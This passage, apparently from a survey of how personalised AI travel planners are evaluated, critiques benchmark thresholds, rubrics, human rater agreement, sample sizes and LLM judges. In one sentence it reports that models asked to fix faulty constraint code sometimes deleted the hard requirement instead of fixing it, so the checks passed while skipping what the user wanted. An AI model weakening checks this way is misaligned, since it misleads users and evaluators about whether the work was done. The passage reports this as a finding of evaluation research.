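To see why the two steps matter, suppose a senior's profile activates five rules on comfort and pace and one rule in each of the other families. One plan is exhausting but otherwise ideal. Another is comfortable and has easy transport, but is too expensive and ignores the traveller's interests.

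| Plan | Comfort and pace (5 rules) | Transport (1) | Budget (1) | Interests (1) | Simple average | Two-step average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Expensive and dull | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The second plan scores higher with the simple average, and the first scores higher with the two-step average. Comfort dominates the simple average only because the designers wrote more rules about it. The two-step average avoids this by weighting the four families equally, but equal weighting is also an assumption. It is a poor one for a senior who can't manage long days, because a plan with the worst possible pacing can still score 0.75.

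### Bad plans or a strict threshold?

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.90 overall for hard constraints and 0.64 for soft preferences on Trip+, but its scores for individual criteria varied widely. It scored at least 0.95 for dates, hotels, party size and budget, and only 0.39 for comfort and pace. Of its valid plans, 99% had pacing problems, such as crowded schedules, too little rest and tight connections.

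The model's scores of 0.90 on requirements and 0.64 on preferences aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of checks passed and the second is an average of coarse grades. The planner could also read each requirement in the request but had to guess what the designers meant by "relaxed". Such guessing can lower a score. When Chaudhuri and colleagues told GPT-4o the typical mealtimes, its meal score on seven-day trips rose from 0.61 to 0.80. The higher score means that the plans matched the students' timetable more closely, but it doesn't show whether travellers would like them.

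The soft-preference score also separates models poorly. Across all 18 models it ranged from 0.57 to 0.66, while scores for hard constraints ranged from 0.46 to 0.90. The best soft-preference score came from Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model than the leading ones. Either current models are about equally good at fitting plans to people, or the rules are too coarse to show the differences.

The 99% figure is so high partly because one fault anywhere in a trip is enough to count. If a plan had 20 pacing checks and an independent 80% chance of passing each, it would have about a 99% chance of failing at least one. But a model that passed 80% of the checks would have a comfort and pace score well above 0.39, so Gemini's plans must lose marks on many of these rules.

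Some of the thresholds look strict. For a relaxed traveller, an active day scores 1 only if it lasts no more than 10 hours. Someone who leaves the hotel at nine in the morning, has lunch and dinner out, and returns at eight in the evening has an 11-hour day, which scores 0.5. Many people would call that an ordinary day on holiday. The benchmark's instructions also call for both lunch and dinner on full sightseeing days, which makes short days harder to arrange.

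So the 99% shows that Gemini's plans are busier than Trip+'s designers think comfortable, but not how many travellers would be worn out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used tourism research to choose what to measure but set the numerical thresholds themselves. They call for calibrating the thresholds against surveys of travellers and records of real choices. A simple first test would be to apply the rules to trips that people of each type took and enjoyed. If nearly all of those trips also had a "pacing problem", the threshold would be too strict.

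*TravelEval*, which scores plans on 22 metrics in six areas, bases its standard for pace on what travellers did. It uses travelogues from Chinese websites to find the median number of attractions per day for four kinds of trip: slow travel, family tours, regular tours and "special forces travel", in which people pack in as much as they can. The score depends on how closely a plan's daily number matches the expected number. Unlike a ceiling, a target of this kind could count against Plan B for the brisk traveller.

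Real trips are a better source than the designers' intuition, and anyone can check the figures. But a median shows what people did, not always what they liked. A family may have seen five sights in a day and regretted it. People who publish travelogues may also travel differently from those who don't. In any group, about half the trips lie above the median and about half below it.

The choice of people also matters. Chaudhuri and colleagues split their three-day requests in half, used a different group of students for each half, and calculated typical values from each group's plans. The average meal score was 0.49 on one half and 0.59 on the other. The requests also differed, so the students may not account for the whole gap, but it is larger than many reported differences between models.

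### Checks written for one request

A profile template is still a rule for a type of person. The next step is to write separate checks for each request. Shao and colleagues did this for 1,154 requests collected through questionnaires. They translated each request into a small programming language that has functions for cost, time, type of activity and distance, and can join them with words such as "and", "or" and "if". These checks can cover requirements that TravelPlanner's fixed list cannot express, such as spending no more than 1,000 yuan in total on meals or reaching Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day.

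Such a language can also express the slow traveller's exception. The check would allow two sights a day, or three if the third is within 300 metres of the hotel. A program can apply this rule as easily as a flat limit, but someone must first think of the exception and write it down.

People often express their wishes in ways that need interpretation. "Local cuisine" means different food in Shanghai and Beijing, and a parent who says their children can't eat spicy food has ruled out most Sichuan restaurants without naming them. In the larger set of 1,000 requests, 78.4% of the coded statements needed an inference like this, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner. When Shao and colleagues asked models to fill in the missing terms, DeepSeek-V3 got 76% right and GPT-4o 53%. Newer models may do better.

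Having a model write all the checks would be much cheaper, but the same experiments show how this can go wrong. With checks that DeepSeek-V3 had written for itself, the planner fully satisfied 37.0% of 154 requests, compared with 45.4% with the human-written checks. When a syntax checker sent faulty code back for correction, some models removed the difficult requirement instead of fixing the code. The code then ran without errors but no longer checked for everything the user wanted. This would be hard to notice in an evaluation, because a missing check makes a plan look better.

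Some requirements cannot be written as code. For these, an evaluator can write a rubric, a list of statements in ordinary language, each worth some points. A language model reads the plan and marks each statement as true or false, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. The slow traveller's rubric might give four points for dinner at the favourite restaurant on the first and last evenings, three for unhurried mornings, two for a free afternoon and one for something new. Plan B would score 8 out of 10 if it met everything except the free afternoon, and Plan A would score 1 if it offered only something new.

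Rubrics also work outside travel because they need no database of hotels or opening hours. Suppose two people ask for a report on whether to buy an electric car. One rents a flat and has nowhere to charge a car, so the rubric should require an account of public chargers nearby. The other has a garage but often drives 300 kilometres to see a parent, so the rubric should cover range in winter. A general rubric for accuracy and clear writing would give the reports the same marks even if each person received the other's. Ning and colleagues' phone tasks, with about five criteria each, also define success for a particular task and user.

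A rubric can reflect a traveller's preferences only if its author has evidence of them. If the author has seen only a profile that says "relaxed, likes food", any more detailed criteria are guesses based on what such people tend to like. The points for each criterion are also guesses unless the traveller sets them. Because the same rubric scores every plan for that request, a mistake in it affects them all in the same way, and repeating the evaluation won't reveal it.

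### Preferences nobody wrote down

The Trip+ profiles have no way to record the slow traveller's wish for a second dinner at a favourite restaurant. The interests they cover are food, nature, culture, art, shopping, landmarks and amusement parks, and none of the rules concerns returning to a familiar place. Under the instructions, planners should choose a different restaurant for each meal unless the user explicitly asks to return to one. A traveller who takes the second dinner for granted, and so never mentions it, would probably get a plan without it.

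Trip+ averages a plan's results on only the rules that apply, and a preference without a rule doesn't affect the score. A plan can therefore score a perfect 1 and still lack what the traveller cared about most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules may not cover everything.

Chaudhuri and colleagues excluded age, gender and education from their personas to avoid prompting biased plans. That is a reasonable precaution, but if an older traveller's age is the only sign that they need shorter walks, leaving it out hides that need from the evaluator too. It would be better to record the need itself, as Trip+ does with its details about mobility.

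Longer profiles would fill some of these gaps, but nobody can list all their preferences in advance. An evaluator can look for the important omissions by asking the travellers what is wrong with plans that pass every rule. If several travellers mention the same problem, it is worth adding a rule for it.

### Trade-offs between rules

Even a complete list of preferences would leave out how they affect one another. For example, under the Trip+ rules for a relaxed traveller, a three-day plan with five sights on the first day and one on each of the others scores 0 for its busiest day and 1 for its daily average of 2.3 sights. These scores average 0.5 whether the traveller would be happy with a busy start followed by two nearly free days or would be too tired to enjoy them.

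Any average also fixes how much each preference counts relative to the others. In the senior's example, the single budget rule counts as much as all five comfort rules together, so avoiding two expensive meals can make up for five kinds of discomfort. Some travellers would accept that trade-off, but others would refuse it however much they saved. Evaluators can learn better weights from data, as Qu and colleagues did, but applying the same weights to everyone still ignores these differences.

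Shao and colleagues do not set a rate for trading one preference against another. When a request has two preferences, one plan beats another only if it is better on at least one and no worse on the other. If each plan is better on one preference, they tie, and each gets half a point. The researchers tested all 15 pairs of their six preferences, comparing plans from a model that was given the preferences with plans made without regard to them. For short local journeys combined with a cheap hotel, the model given the preferences scored only 0.10. Since every tie adds half a point, the other plans must have won at least 80% of these comparisons.

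This method picks the better plan when one is better in every respect, but it cannot rank plans when the traveller has to trade one preference against another. Suppose the brisk traveller wants to see many sights and spend little time on buses. Plan A includes more sights, and Plan B involves less time on buses. The method treats the plans as tied, although the brisk traveller would choose Plan A without hesitation.

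*TravelEval* includes two planning programs, one that may go moderately over budget to give the traveller a better time and one that keeps strictly to the limit. The first kept 62.7% of its plans within budget and scored 6.00 for the value of the experience, weighted by the user's preferences. The second kept 92.2% within budget and scored 5.50. A traveller with savings might gladly pay more for the better experience, but one who borrowed the money for the trip probably would not.

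## Asking people to score plans

It is hard to write a rule for whether a better trip is worth an extra $200, but most travellers could decide for themselves in a few seconds. Researchers therefore often ask people to judge finished plans. If these people know nothing about the traveller, their judgements reveal little about personal fit, and other measures should not necessarily be expected to match them.

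### Twenty invented trips

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *TravelAgent*, tested a planning system of that name against a simpler agent built on GPT-4. People used both systems to plan 20 trips and scored them from 1 to 10:

| Criterion | TravelAgent | GPT-4 agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 9.56 | 8.16 | 1.40 |
| Comprehensiveness | 8.87 | 6.25 | 2.62 |
| Personalization | 8.44 | 4.31 | 4.13 |

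The gap in personalization is probably too large to be due to an unlucky choice of trips. The paper gives no measure of spread, but if the gap varied from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) would still run from 2.7 to 5.5.

It is less clear what the raters were scoring, because they hadn't asked for these trips. Chen, Ge and colleagues wrote the 20 request forms themselves. One is for three adults who like French food and are going from Paris to Lyon in August. Each form lists the cities, dates, number of adults, ages of any children and only one preference, the type of restaurant. Yet the raters had to judge whether the plans considered "personal financial status" and whether their intensity suited the traveller's "personal habits". They knew nothing about the three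 adults' income or habits, so they had to imagine them or use their own.

The comparison also favoured TravelAgent in two ways. One criterion for personalisation was whether the system collected enough personal information. TravelAgent asks users to like or pass on attractions as it plans, so it could earn points for asking even if the answers didn't improve the plan. The raters also scored each system after using it, so they knew which one had made which plan.

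The paper doesn't state how many raters there were. If one person scored all 20 trips, the averages would reflect that person's opinions and be weak evidence of anyone else's. With 20 raters, the scores would at least show whether different people agreed.

One of the published plans suggests that the raters weren't checking details closely. TravelAgent planned a trip to Shanghai for a couple with a three-year-old. On the second day, the plan has them eat dinner at a restaurant in Des Plaines, Illinois, and return to their Shanghai hostel ten minutes after the meal. The next evening's dinner is in Florida. This plan's score isn't published, but the average for rationality was 9.56, so the raters can't have marked many plans down heavily. The GPT-4 agent's plan for the same family included a day at Disneyland, which many parents would think suited a three-year-old better than TravelAgent's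 visit to the former home of Sun Yat-sen.

### How many comparisons are enough

A gap of four points is unusual. When two planners are closer, 20 trips are too few to show which is better. Suppose raters compare the two plans for each trip and prefer the new planner's in 13 of 20. Its win rate is 65%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 43% to 82%, so it could be much better or slightly worse than the other planner. Even if the two were equally good, the new planner would win 13 or more times in about 13% of such studies.

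An evaluator can work out the necessary number of comparisons before starting. Let p be the true win rate, and suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting that it differs from 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number needed is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
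| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Halving a preference rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect the preference. In tests by Qu and colleagues, travel experts preferred GPT-5.4's plans 47.7% of the time over those of a much smaller model trained for the task. The difference from 50% wasn't statistically significant, but they rightly note that this doesn't prove the two models are equal. If the true rate were 47.7%, it would take about 3,700 comparisons to reliably distinguish it from 50%.

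The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't if the same people make many of them. Someone who dislikes early starts will mark them down in every pair. If each rater makes m comparisons and the correlation between a rater's verdicts is ρ, then n comparisons are worth only about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 78 raters, ten comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1, 780 comparisons are worth about 410.

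Comparing closely matched plans can make a small study more precise. *AlterAtlas* (Huang, Du and Zhang, 2026) tested a system that simulates a traveller's day, looks for problems such as fatigue, and revises the plan. Two people scored the plans for 51 invented travellers before and after revision, without knowing which version was which. The average score for how well the plan matched the traveller rose from 7.78 to 8.28 out of 10. The 95% interval for the gain, calculated from the published spread, is about 0.2 to 0.8 points, so the revisions probably helped in these two raters' judgement. The interval accounts for the choice of travellers but not the choice of raters.

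### The traveller, the expert and the stranger

The two raters in Huang and colleagues' study were both 23 and had lived in the area for seven and ten years. They received a description of the traveller, a map, the time allowed at each stop, photographs and links. They used their local knowledge to check opening hours and distances. A local expert may know things the traveller would discover only on arrival, such as that a street is steep or that a restaurant always has a queue.

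However, an expert knows only what the description contains about the traveller. In this case a language model wrote the descriptions, so there were no real travellers to disagree with the scores. The experts could judge whether a plan matched a written preference for quiet cafés, but not whether the traveller would have enjoyed the day.

Huang and colleagues also asked 11 people to plan a day out for themselves and a companion, or for themselves in two different states, such as with and without a child. Seven of them chose neighbourhoods they expected to visit. These participants knew things an expert could not have learned from a profile. One saw a warning about a small restaurant and remembered how serious a friend's allergy was. Another realised that the system was treating their mother's back trouble as worse than it was.

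Travellers have weaknesses as raters too. The 11 participants rated their confidence that their group would enjoy the plan at 6.0 out of 7 when they made it with AlterAtlas, and 4.4 when they used their usual tools. But they knew which tool the researchers had built, and they gave these scores before travelling. When the researchers contacted them five months later, four had taken the trip and used the plan.

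Hired strangers are easier to find than either group. Nimasha and colleagues asked three people to score from 1 to 5 how well each of 100 plans fit a user profile and request, mainly to see whether GPT-4o would give similar scores. The plans deliberately varied in how personalised they were, which makes agreement easier because nearly anyone can tell a plan that follows a profile from one that ignores it. Choosing between two plans that both follow the profile is harder for strangers, because they know nothing about the user beyond the profile and request.

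The instructions also matter, because a rater can judge a plan by their own taste, the described traveller's taste or what people generally like. Raters may not be able to switch between these at will. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces. Half were told to use their own taste and half to rate as other people would. For the artworks, 74% of taste was particular to the rater in the first group and 68% in the second. Imagining one well-described traveller may be easier than imagining "others in general", but an expert who dislikes packed days could still mark down Plan A when rating it for the brisk traveller.

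### Turning a verdict into true or false

Some evaluators replace scores with a list of yes-or-no questions. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTravel*, did this for a planner in the business-travel app of DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Annotators marked each plan true or false on seven points:

- The planner understood the request.
- The plan is complete.
- The traveller could carry it out.
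- The bookings are available, reasonably priced and within company policy.
- The answer came quickly and gave clear reasons.
- The plan matches the user's history and preferences.
- The plan contains no invented facts.

A plan passes only if all seven are true. As with a rule-based check, anyone can see why a plan failed. Some mistakes are also easy to find. When the team double-checked a sample of 200 plans, they found that 7% of the human verdicts were wrong. A second annotator can settle whether a hotel has rooms, but may only add another opinion on whether a plan matches someone's preferences.

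A true-or-false mark also doesn't show how well a plan fits. An annotator could reasonably mark Plan B true for the slow traveller with or without the second dinner, since it would be slow and comfortable either way, but the traveller would much prefer the version with the dinner.

In three months of use, 76.62% of plans met the user's personal requirements, the lowest of the seven figures, yet 82.58% passed overall. A plan had to pass on all seven to pass overall, so if both figures described the same plans, the overall rate could not exceed 76.62%. (If the seven results were independent, only about 40% of plans would pass.) The figures may come from different sets of plans, or the annotators may not have applied the all-seven rule strictly. Either way, the 82.58% is weak evidence that the plans suited their users.

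Ning, Chen and colleagues also report a "real-world user study" of 50 cases. The requests came from real users, but the scores are again on the annotation team's seven points, so the study doesn't show what those users thought of their plans. With only 50 cases, the results are also imprecise. If 80% of the plans passed on one point, the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 89%.

### Two hundred and three travel specialists

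The largest of the expert studies avoids many of these problems. Qu and colleagues recruited 203 professional trip designers with at least two years' experience and confirmed their employment through travel agencies. Each specialist judged only destinations they knew. Three models wrote the plans, and the researchers removed any that broke basic rules on format or common sense, so the specialists didn't spend time on plans with errors such as visits to closed museums. Three specialists independently judged each of the remaining 1,468 pairs of plans.

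For every pair, a specialist could choose plan A, plan B or neither. Without the third option, a specialist comparing two poor plans would have to favour the less bad one.

The specialists knew more about the destinations than about the travellers. They had the user's own words for free-form requests, but the researchers had added preferences to the minimal requests, such as a budget or a relaxed pace, drawn from a fixed list. Because those preferences didn't come from the users, even a specialist who followed them perfectly would not have been judging what the original user wanted.

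Two specialists who judged the same pair gave the same answer 71.69% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's version compares two raters. Fleiss's version handles more than two and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group gives each answer. (For numerical scores, a weighted version treats a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.) Qu and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.50, which implies chance agreement of about 43%:

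κ = (0.717 − 0.429) ÷ (1 − 0.429) = 0.50

Chance agreement would be about 43% if, for example, specialists chose A 46% of the time, B 46% and neither 8%. A kappa of 0.50 means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

All three specialists agreed on 59.00% of the plan pairs. When they split two against one, only one of the three possible pairs of specialists agrees, and when all three answers differ, none do. The 71.69% agreement between pairs of specialists must therefore equal the unanimous share plus a third of the two-against-one share. This means the specialists split two against one on about 38% of the plan pairs and gave three different answers on about 3%.

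### The estimate of 83.9%

Qu and colleagues used the agreement rate to estimate how often a typical specialist picks the right answer. They assume that every pair has one true answer, that each specialist picks it with the same probability r, and that a specialist who gets it wrong is equally likely to pick either of the other two options.

Two specialists can then agree in two ways. Both may find the true answer, which has probability r². Or both may make the same mistake. Each wrong option has probability (1 − r) ÷ 2, so the chance that both specialists choose a particular one is that number squared. There are two wrong options, which gives:

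Agreement = r² + 2 × [(1 − r) ÷ 2]² = r² + (1 − r)² ÷ 2

Setting this equal to 0.7169 and rearranging gives 3r² − 2r − 0.4338 = 0, whose solution above one half is r = 0.839. On these assumptions, a typical specialist finds the true answer 83.9% of the time. Qu and colleagues treat that figure as a ceiling when they assess automatic scores.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the disagreements are mistakes. Suppose no specialist makes a mistake. For each pair, 83.9% of them sincerely prefer one plan, and the others divide equally between preferring the second plan and thinking neither is good enough. Two specialists chosen at random would again agree 71.69% of the time. The equation is the same, but r is now the share of specialists with the most common preference.

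Qu and colleagues checked the model by calculating how often three specialists should all agree. The prediction was about 59%, almost exactly what they had observed. This match doesn't favour the model over the explanation based on taste, which predicts the same figure. Most of the match is also unavoidable. If pairwise agreement among three raters is 71.69%, all three must agree in at least (3 × 0.7169 − 1) ÷ 2, or 57.5%, of cases, whatever the reason for the disagreements.

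### What a majority vote removes

Which explanation is right affects what the researchers should do next. Qu and colleagues used the majority answer for each pair as its label and left out pairs with no majority. This is a good method if disagreements are mistakes, because the majority of three specialists who are each right 83.9% of the time will be right about 93% of the time, and a larger panel would do better still.

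If specialists disagree because their tastes differ, a majority vote treats the most common preference as if everyone shared it. Suppose that 83.9% of specialists prefer Plan A and the rest share the slow traveller's taste. A panel of three would choose Plan A about 93% of the time, and a panel of 51 would almost always choose it. Adding specialists would make the label more consistent, but it would still be wrong for the slow traveller.

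When Qu and colleagues compared planners, they kept only the pairs of plans on which all three specialists agreed. This reduces the effect of careless answers, but it also removes the pairs most likely to divide travellers, such as a packed plan against a relaxed one. The win rates therefore come mostly from pairs where taste matters least.

Unanimity doesn't prove a good fit either. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out that raters can agree with one another and share the same bias. Professional trip planners, for example, may all have learned to value famous sights and efficient routes, so three of them could all choose Plan A and be wrong about what suits the slow traveller.

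Researchers who study human labelling have long recognised this problem. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and "signal" when it comes from the nature of the task. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a model in which every rating is a valid judgement and the variation reflects real differences between people. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) also notes that disagreement on subjective tasks can be useful information.

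Not all disagreement between scorers is a matter of taste. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had annotators score how subjective various texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, the correlation between any two annotators' first scores was below 0.25. Two of them later scored the same texts again, and the correlation between them rose to 0.68. Each annotator's new scores agreed better with the other's than with their own earlier ones. Most of the original disagreement can't have come from settled opinions, since it largely disappeared on the second attempt.

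### Asking the same person twice

Asking specialists to judge the same plans again can separate carelessness from preference. A specialist who chose Plan A because they like full days will probably choose it again, while one who chose it carelessly may well switch to Plan B. Qu and colleagues report no repeat judgements, so we can't tell from their data how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

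Suppose they had shown each specialist the same pairs a week later. If the disagreements were pure chance, specialists would agree with their own earlier answers about as often as with a colleague's, or 72% of the time. If the disagreements were entirely stable taste, specialists would always repeat themselves. A result between these would give a rough estimate:

Stable share of disagreement = (self-agreement − agreement with others) ÷ (1 − agreement with others)

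If specialists gave the same judgement again 90% of the time, the stable share of their disagreement would be (0.90 − 0.717) ÷ 0.283, or about 65%. A majority vote would then discard more differences in taste than errors.

Ratings of faces give a real example of this gap. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares raters' answers with their own earlier answers and with other people's. For how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, the correlation was 0.87 with raters' own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's, so personal taste could have had little effect. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Raters were less consistent about dominance, but they also had lasting differences from one another.

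The same idea works for numerical scores. Suppose the brisk and slow travellers each score both plans out of 10, and do so again a week later:

| Traveller | Plan A, first week | Plan A, second week | Plan B, first week | Plan B, second week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Slow | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Nearly all the variation in these scores comes from the travellers' different tastes. Each traveller's scores change by only one point from week to week, while the two travellers differ by four points on each plan. Both plans average 6.5, so reporting only the averages would make them look equally good.

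With more raters and plans, a statistical model can divide the variation in scores into parts. Differences between plans that all raters see count as shared taste. Persistent differences that depend on the combination of rater and plan count as private taste. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* explains that identifying private taste requires at least two sets of ratings from each person, because with only one set, a private preference can't be distinguished from a slip.

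Leder and colleagues used this method with a week between sessions. For the women who rated by their own taste, the variation divided as follows, with small effects of the session left out:

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some raters scoring higher overall | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

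The private share of taste is the second row divided by the sum of the first two. For the artworks, it is 46.5 ÷ (46.5 + 15.9), or about 74%, and for the faces it is about 36%. The raters were mostly psychology students in Vienna, and the percentages can't be assumed to hold for travel plans. But the same people, using the same scale, shared much more of their taste in faces than in artworks. Similarly, most people may agree about long waits in a travel plan but disagree about its pace.

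Repeat ratings don't always separate mistakes from preferences. Someone who remembers last week's answer may repeat it to seem consistent, so a mistake can look like a preference. A misunderstanding can also persist, as when a rater twice fails to notice that the hotel is an hour from the city. Preferences also change, so a different answer isn't always an error. Asking raters for a short reason helps with the first two problems, because "I like full days" and "I thought the hotel was central" call for different responses. Qu and colleagues collected their specialists' reasons, which could be sorted into preferences and misunderstandings.

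### What more raters can and cannot fix

A larger panel makes an average more precise. In Leder and colleagues' study, two women's ratings of the artworks correlated at only about 0.2, but the average over each group of roughly 47 women had a reliability of 0.92, so another group of the same kind would have ranked the artworks in almost the same order.

But that ranking would be a poor guide to what any one of the women liked. If two raters' scores typically have a correlation of 0.2, one rater's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with even a perfectly measured average. The women's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with their own ratings from a week earlier. A woman's own earlier rating was therefore a better guide to what she liked than the average rating from any number of other people.

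A large panel is still the right choice for some questions. A company that must choose one planner for all its customers needs to know which planner most of them would prefer, and it can find out by averaging many people's verdicts. A large panel also lets the company report how those verdicts were divided. "Preferred by 60% of raters" could mean that all the raters had only slight preferences or that 60% loved the plans and 40% hated them, and only the second is a reason to give different people different plans.

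Human raters are slow and expensive, however. Those in Huang and colleagues' study took about nine minutes per plan, or more than 15 hours each for 102 plans. At that speed, 780 comparisons of two plans would take 234 hours with one rater per pair and about 700 with three. The researchers paid their participants $30 for a 90-minute session, or $20 an hour. At that rate, 234 hours would cost about $4,700, and specialists would charge more. A developer who changes the planner every week can't repeat such a study each time, and a comparison with an old model may be of little use by the time the results are ready.

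The easiest improvement is to give each group of raters the questions it can answer. Programs can check opening hours, and local experts can look for the steep streets and long queues that programs miss. Only plans that pass these checks need to go to people who might take the trip. For example, 100 travellers could each compare eight pairs of plans for a trip they intend to take, then compare two of the pairs again a week later. At 18 minutes a comparison, this would take 300 hours and give 800 first-time choices and 200 repeated ones. The repeated choices would show how often travellers contradict themselves, which limits how well any other judge could predict their choices.

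## Using a language model as the judge

A language model can compare two itineraries in seconds, so a developer can repeat the evaluation whenever the planner changes. This has made LLM judges much more common than studies with travellers or other users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 conference on language technology. Seventeen used LLM judges, and only two included a study with the system's intended users.

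### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first chooses between pointwise and pairwise judging, often based on how many judgements each requires. Comparing ten planners on one request takes ten scores from a pointwise judge, but 45 comparisons from a pairwise judge if every planner is compared with every other. TripTailor, by Shen and colleagues, combines the two methods. Its judge reads a real itinerary and a generated one together, writes an analysis of both, and then scores each from 1 to 5.

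The judge also needs written criteria. TripTailor's prompt covers experiences, intensity, food, accommodation, transport and total budget, and most of these refer to what the traveller asked for. Intensity, for example, means how well the plan matches the requested pace. The budget criterion, however, favours slightly higher costs if they pay for premium experiences and treats "strict cost-cutting" as a fault if it sacrifices them, although many travellers would rather save the money. Like TravelPlanner's ban on repeated restaurants, this instruction applies one taste to everyone, and it is harder to notice in a page of prose than in a list of rules.

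Next, the evaluator decides what information about the traveller to give the judge. TripTailor provides only the traveller's request, which states the pace, budget and interests. Other evaluators add a profile of the traveller. If the planner and the judge receive the same profile, the score measures how well the planner followed it. If the judge also receives information that the planner lacked, such as the traveller's comments on earlier trips, the score can measure how well the planner inferred preferences it wasn't given.

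Judging every planner's output against the same reference plan makes their results easier to compare. But the judge may treat the reference as an answer key and mark down a good plan for being different. Shen and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the two plans neutral labels, so the prompt doesn't reveal which one is real.

The order of the plans matters because many judges favour whichever comes first. Suppose a judge would give a real itinerary and a generated one 4 each, but adds a point to the one at the top of the prompt:

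| Order | Real plan | Generated plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated plan first | 4 | 5 | Generated plan wins |
| Real plan first | 5 | 4 | Real plan wins |
| Average of both orders | 4.5 | 4.5 | Tie |

An evaluator who showed the judge the plans in only the first order would report a win that was due entirely to the generated plan's position. Shen and colleagues used both orders with each of two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and averaged the four results to reach each verdict.

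Using several judges reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but the result can depend on how their scores are combined. Suppose GPT-4o scores the generated plan 5 and the real one 3, while DeepSeek-V3 scores them 3 and 4. The generated plan has the higher average, 4 to 3.5, because averaging gives more influence to the judge with the larger gap between its scores. A vote would be a tie, since each judge prefers a different plan.

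Judges can reach different conclusions about a person even when they see the same evidence. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) compared two judge models on which of several AI personas each of 1,050 students would like best. With each judge's results added up over 24 questions per student, the two judges picked the same favourite for 79% of students. For the other 21%, at least one judge must be wrong, which an evaluation with a single judge would not have revealed.

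Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for ties. In TripTailor, a generated plan surpasses the real one only if it scores higher, so a tie counts in favour of the real plan. If a planner were exactly as good as the real itineraries and 30% of comparisons ended in ties, its surpassing rate would be 35%. A reader who expected 50% from an equally good planner would think it much worse than it was. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately avoids this misreading.

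Shen and colleagues checked the whole procedure against human rankings of 100 plans. People also preferred 72% of the plans that the LLM judges preferred to the real itinerary, and the judges found 62% of the plans that people preferred to it. These percentages fit counts of 13 out of 18 and 13 out of 21. On those counts, the judges agreed with people about 87 of the 100 plans, only 8 more than if they had always chosen the real itinerary.

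TripTailor's published rule accepts a plan if either the LLM judges or the reward model prefers it. On the same 100 plans, the rule accepted 90% of the plans people preferred, but people preferred only 61% of the plans it accepted. These figures are consistent with the rule accepting 31 plans and people accepting 21, so the published rates may be about 1.5 times as high as human judges would give.

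### How often judges agree with travel experts

Qu and colleagues provide a harder test, because their plans had already passed basic checks and contained few obvious mistakes. They compared the choices of five judge models with the majority votes of their travel specialists, leaving out pairs for which the specialists had no clear winner. In the pointwise version, the model scored each plan from 0 to 100, and the higher-scoring plan counted as its choice. In the pairwise version, the model had to choose one of the two plans.

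The pointwise judges matched the experts on 43% to 52% of pairs when ties counted as errors, and the pairwise judges on 54% to 60%. At first sight, pointwise judging looks no better than tossing a coin. But a coin never ties. If a judge ties on a share t of the pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right only (1 − t) ÷ 2 of the time, so each pointwise judge has its own chance level. The share of ties follows from the published accuracies with and without them:

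| Judge | Pointwise ties | Pointwise accuracy, ties as errors | Chance level | Pointwise accuracy, ties settled by coin | Pairwise accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 47.4% | 41.6% | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 43.2% | 34.8% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 51.2% | 41.8% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 51.6% | 42.5% | 59.2% | 58.2% |
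| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6% | 51.4% | 47.1% | 54.3% | 54.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest pointwise accuracy in the table, but it also tied most often. When it did choose a winner, it was right 62.0% of the time, more than any other judge. If a coin toss settled the ties, every model's pointwise accuracy would be within 1.5 points of its pairwise accuracy. The pairwise judges therefore seem to have scored higher mainly because they had to choose a winner, and to have had little extra insight into the plans.

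The sample is also small. Most of the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 213 pairs (for example, 60.1% is 128 pairs), which implies a margin of error of nearly seven points either way. In pairwise judging, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the experts on about 116 pairs, and random guessing would match at least that many about one time in ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 128 matches would be very unlikely by chance.

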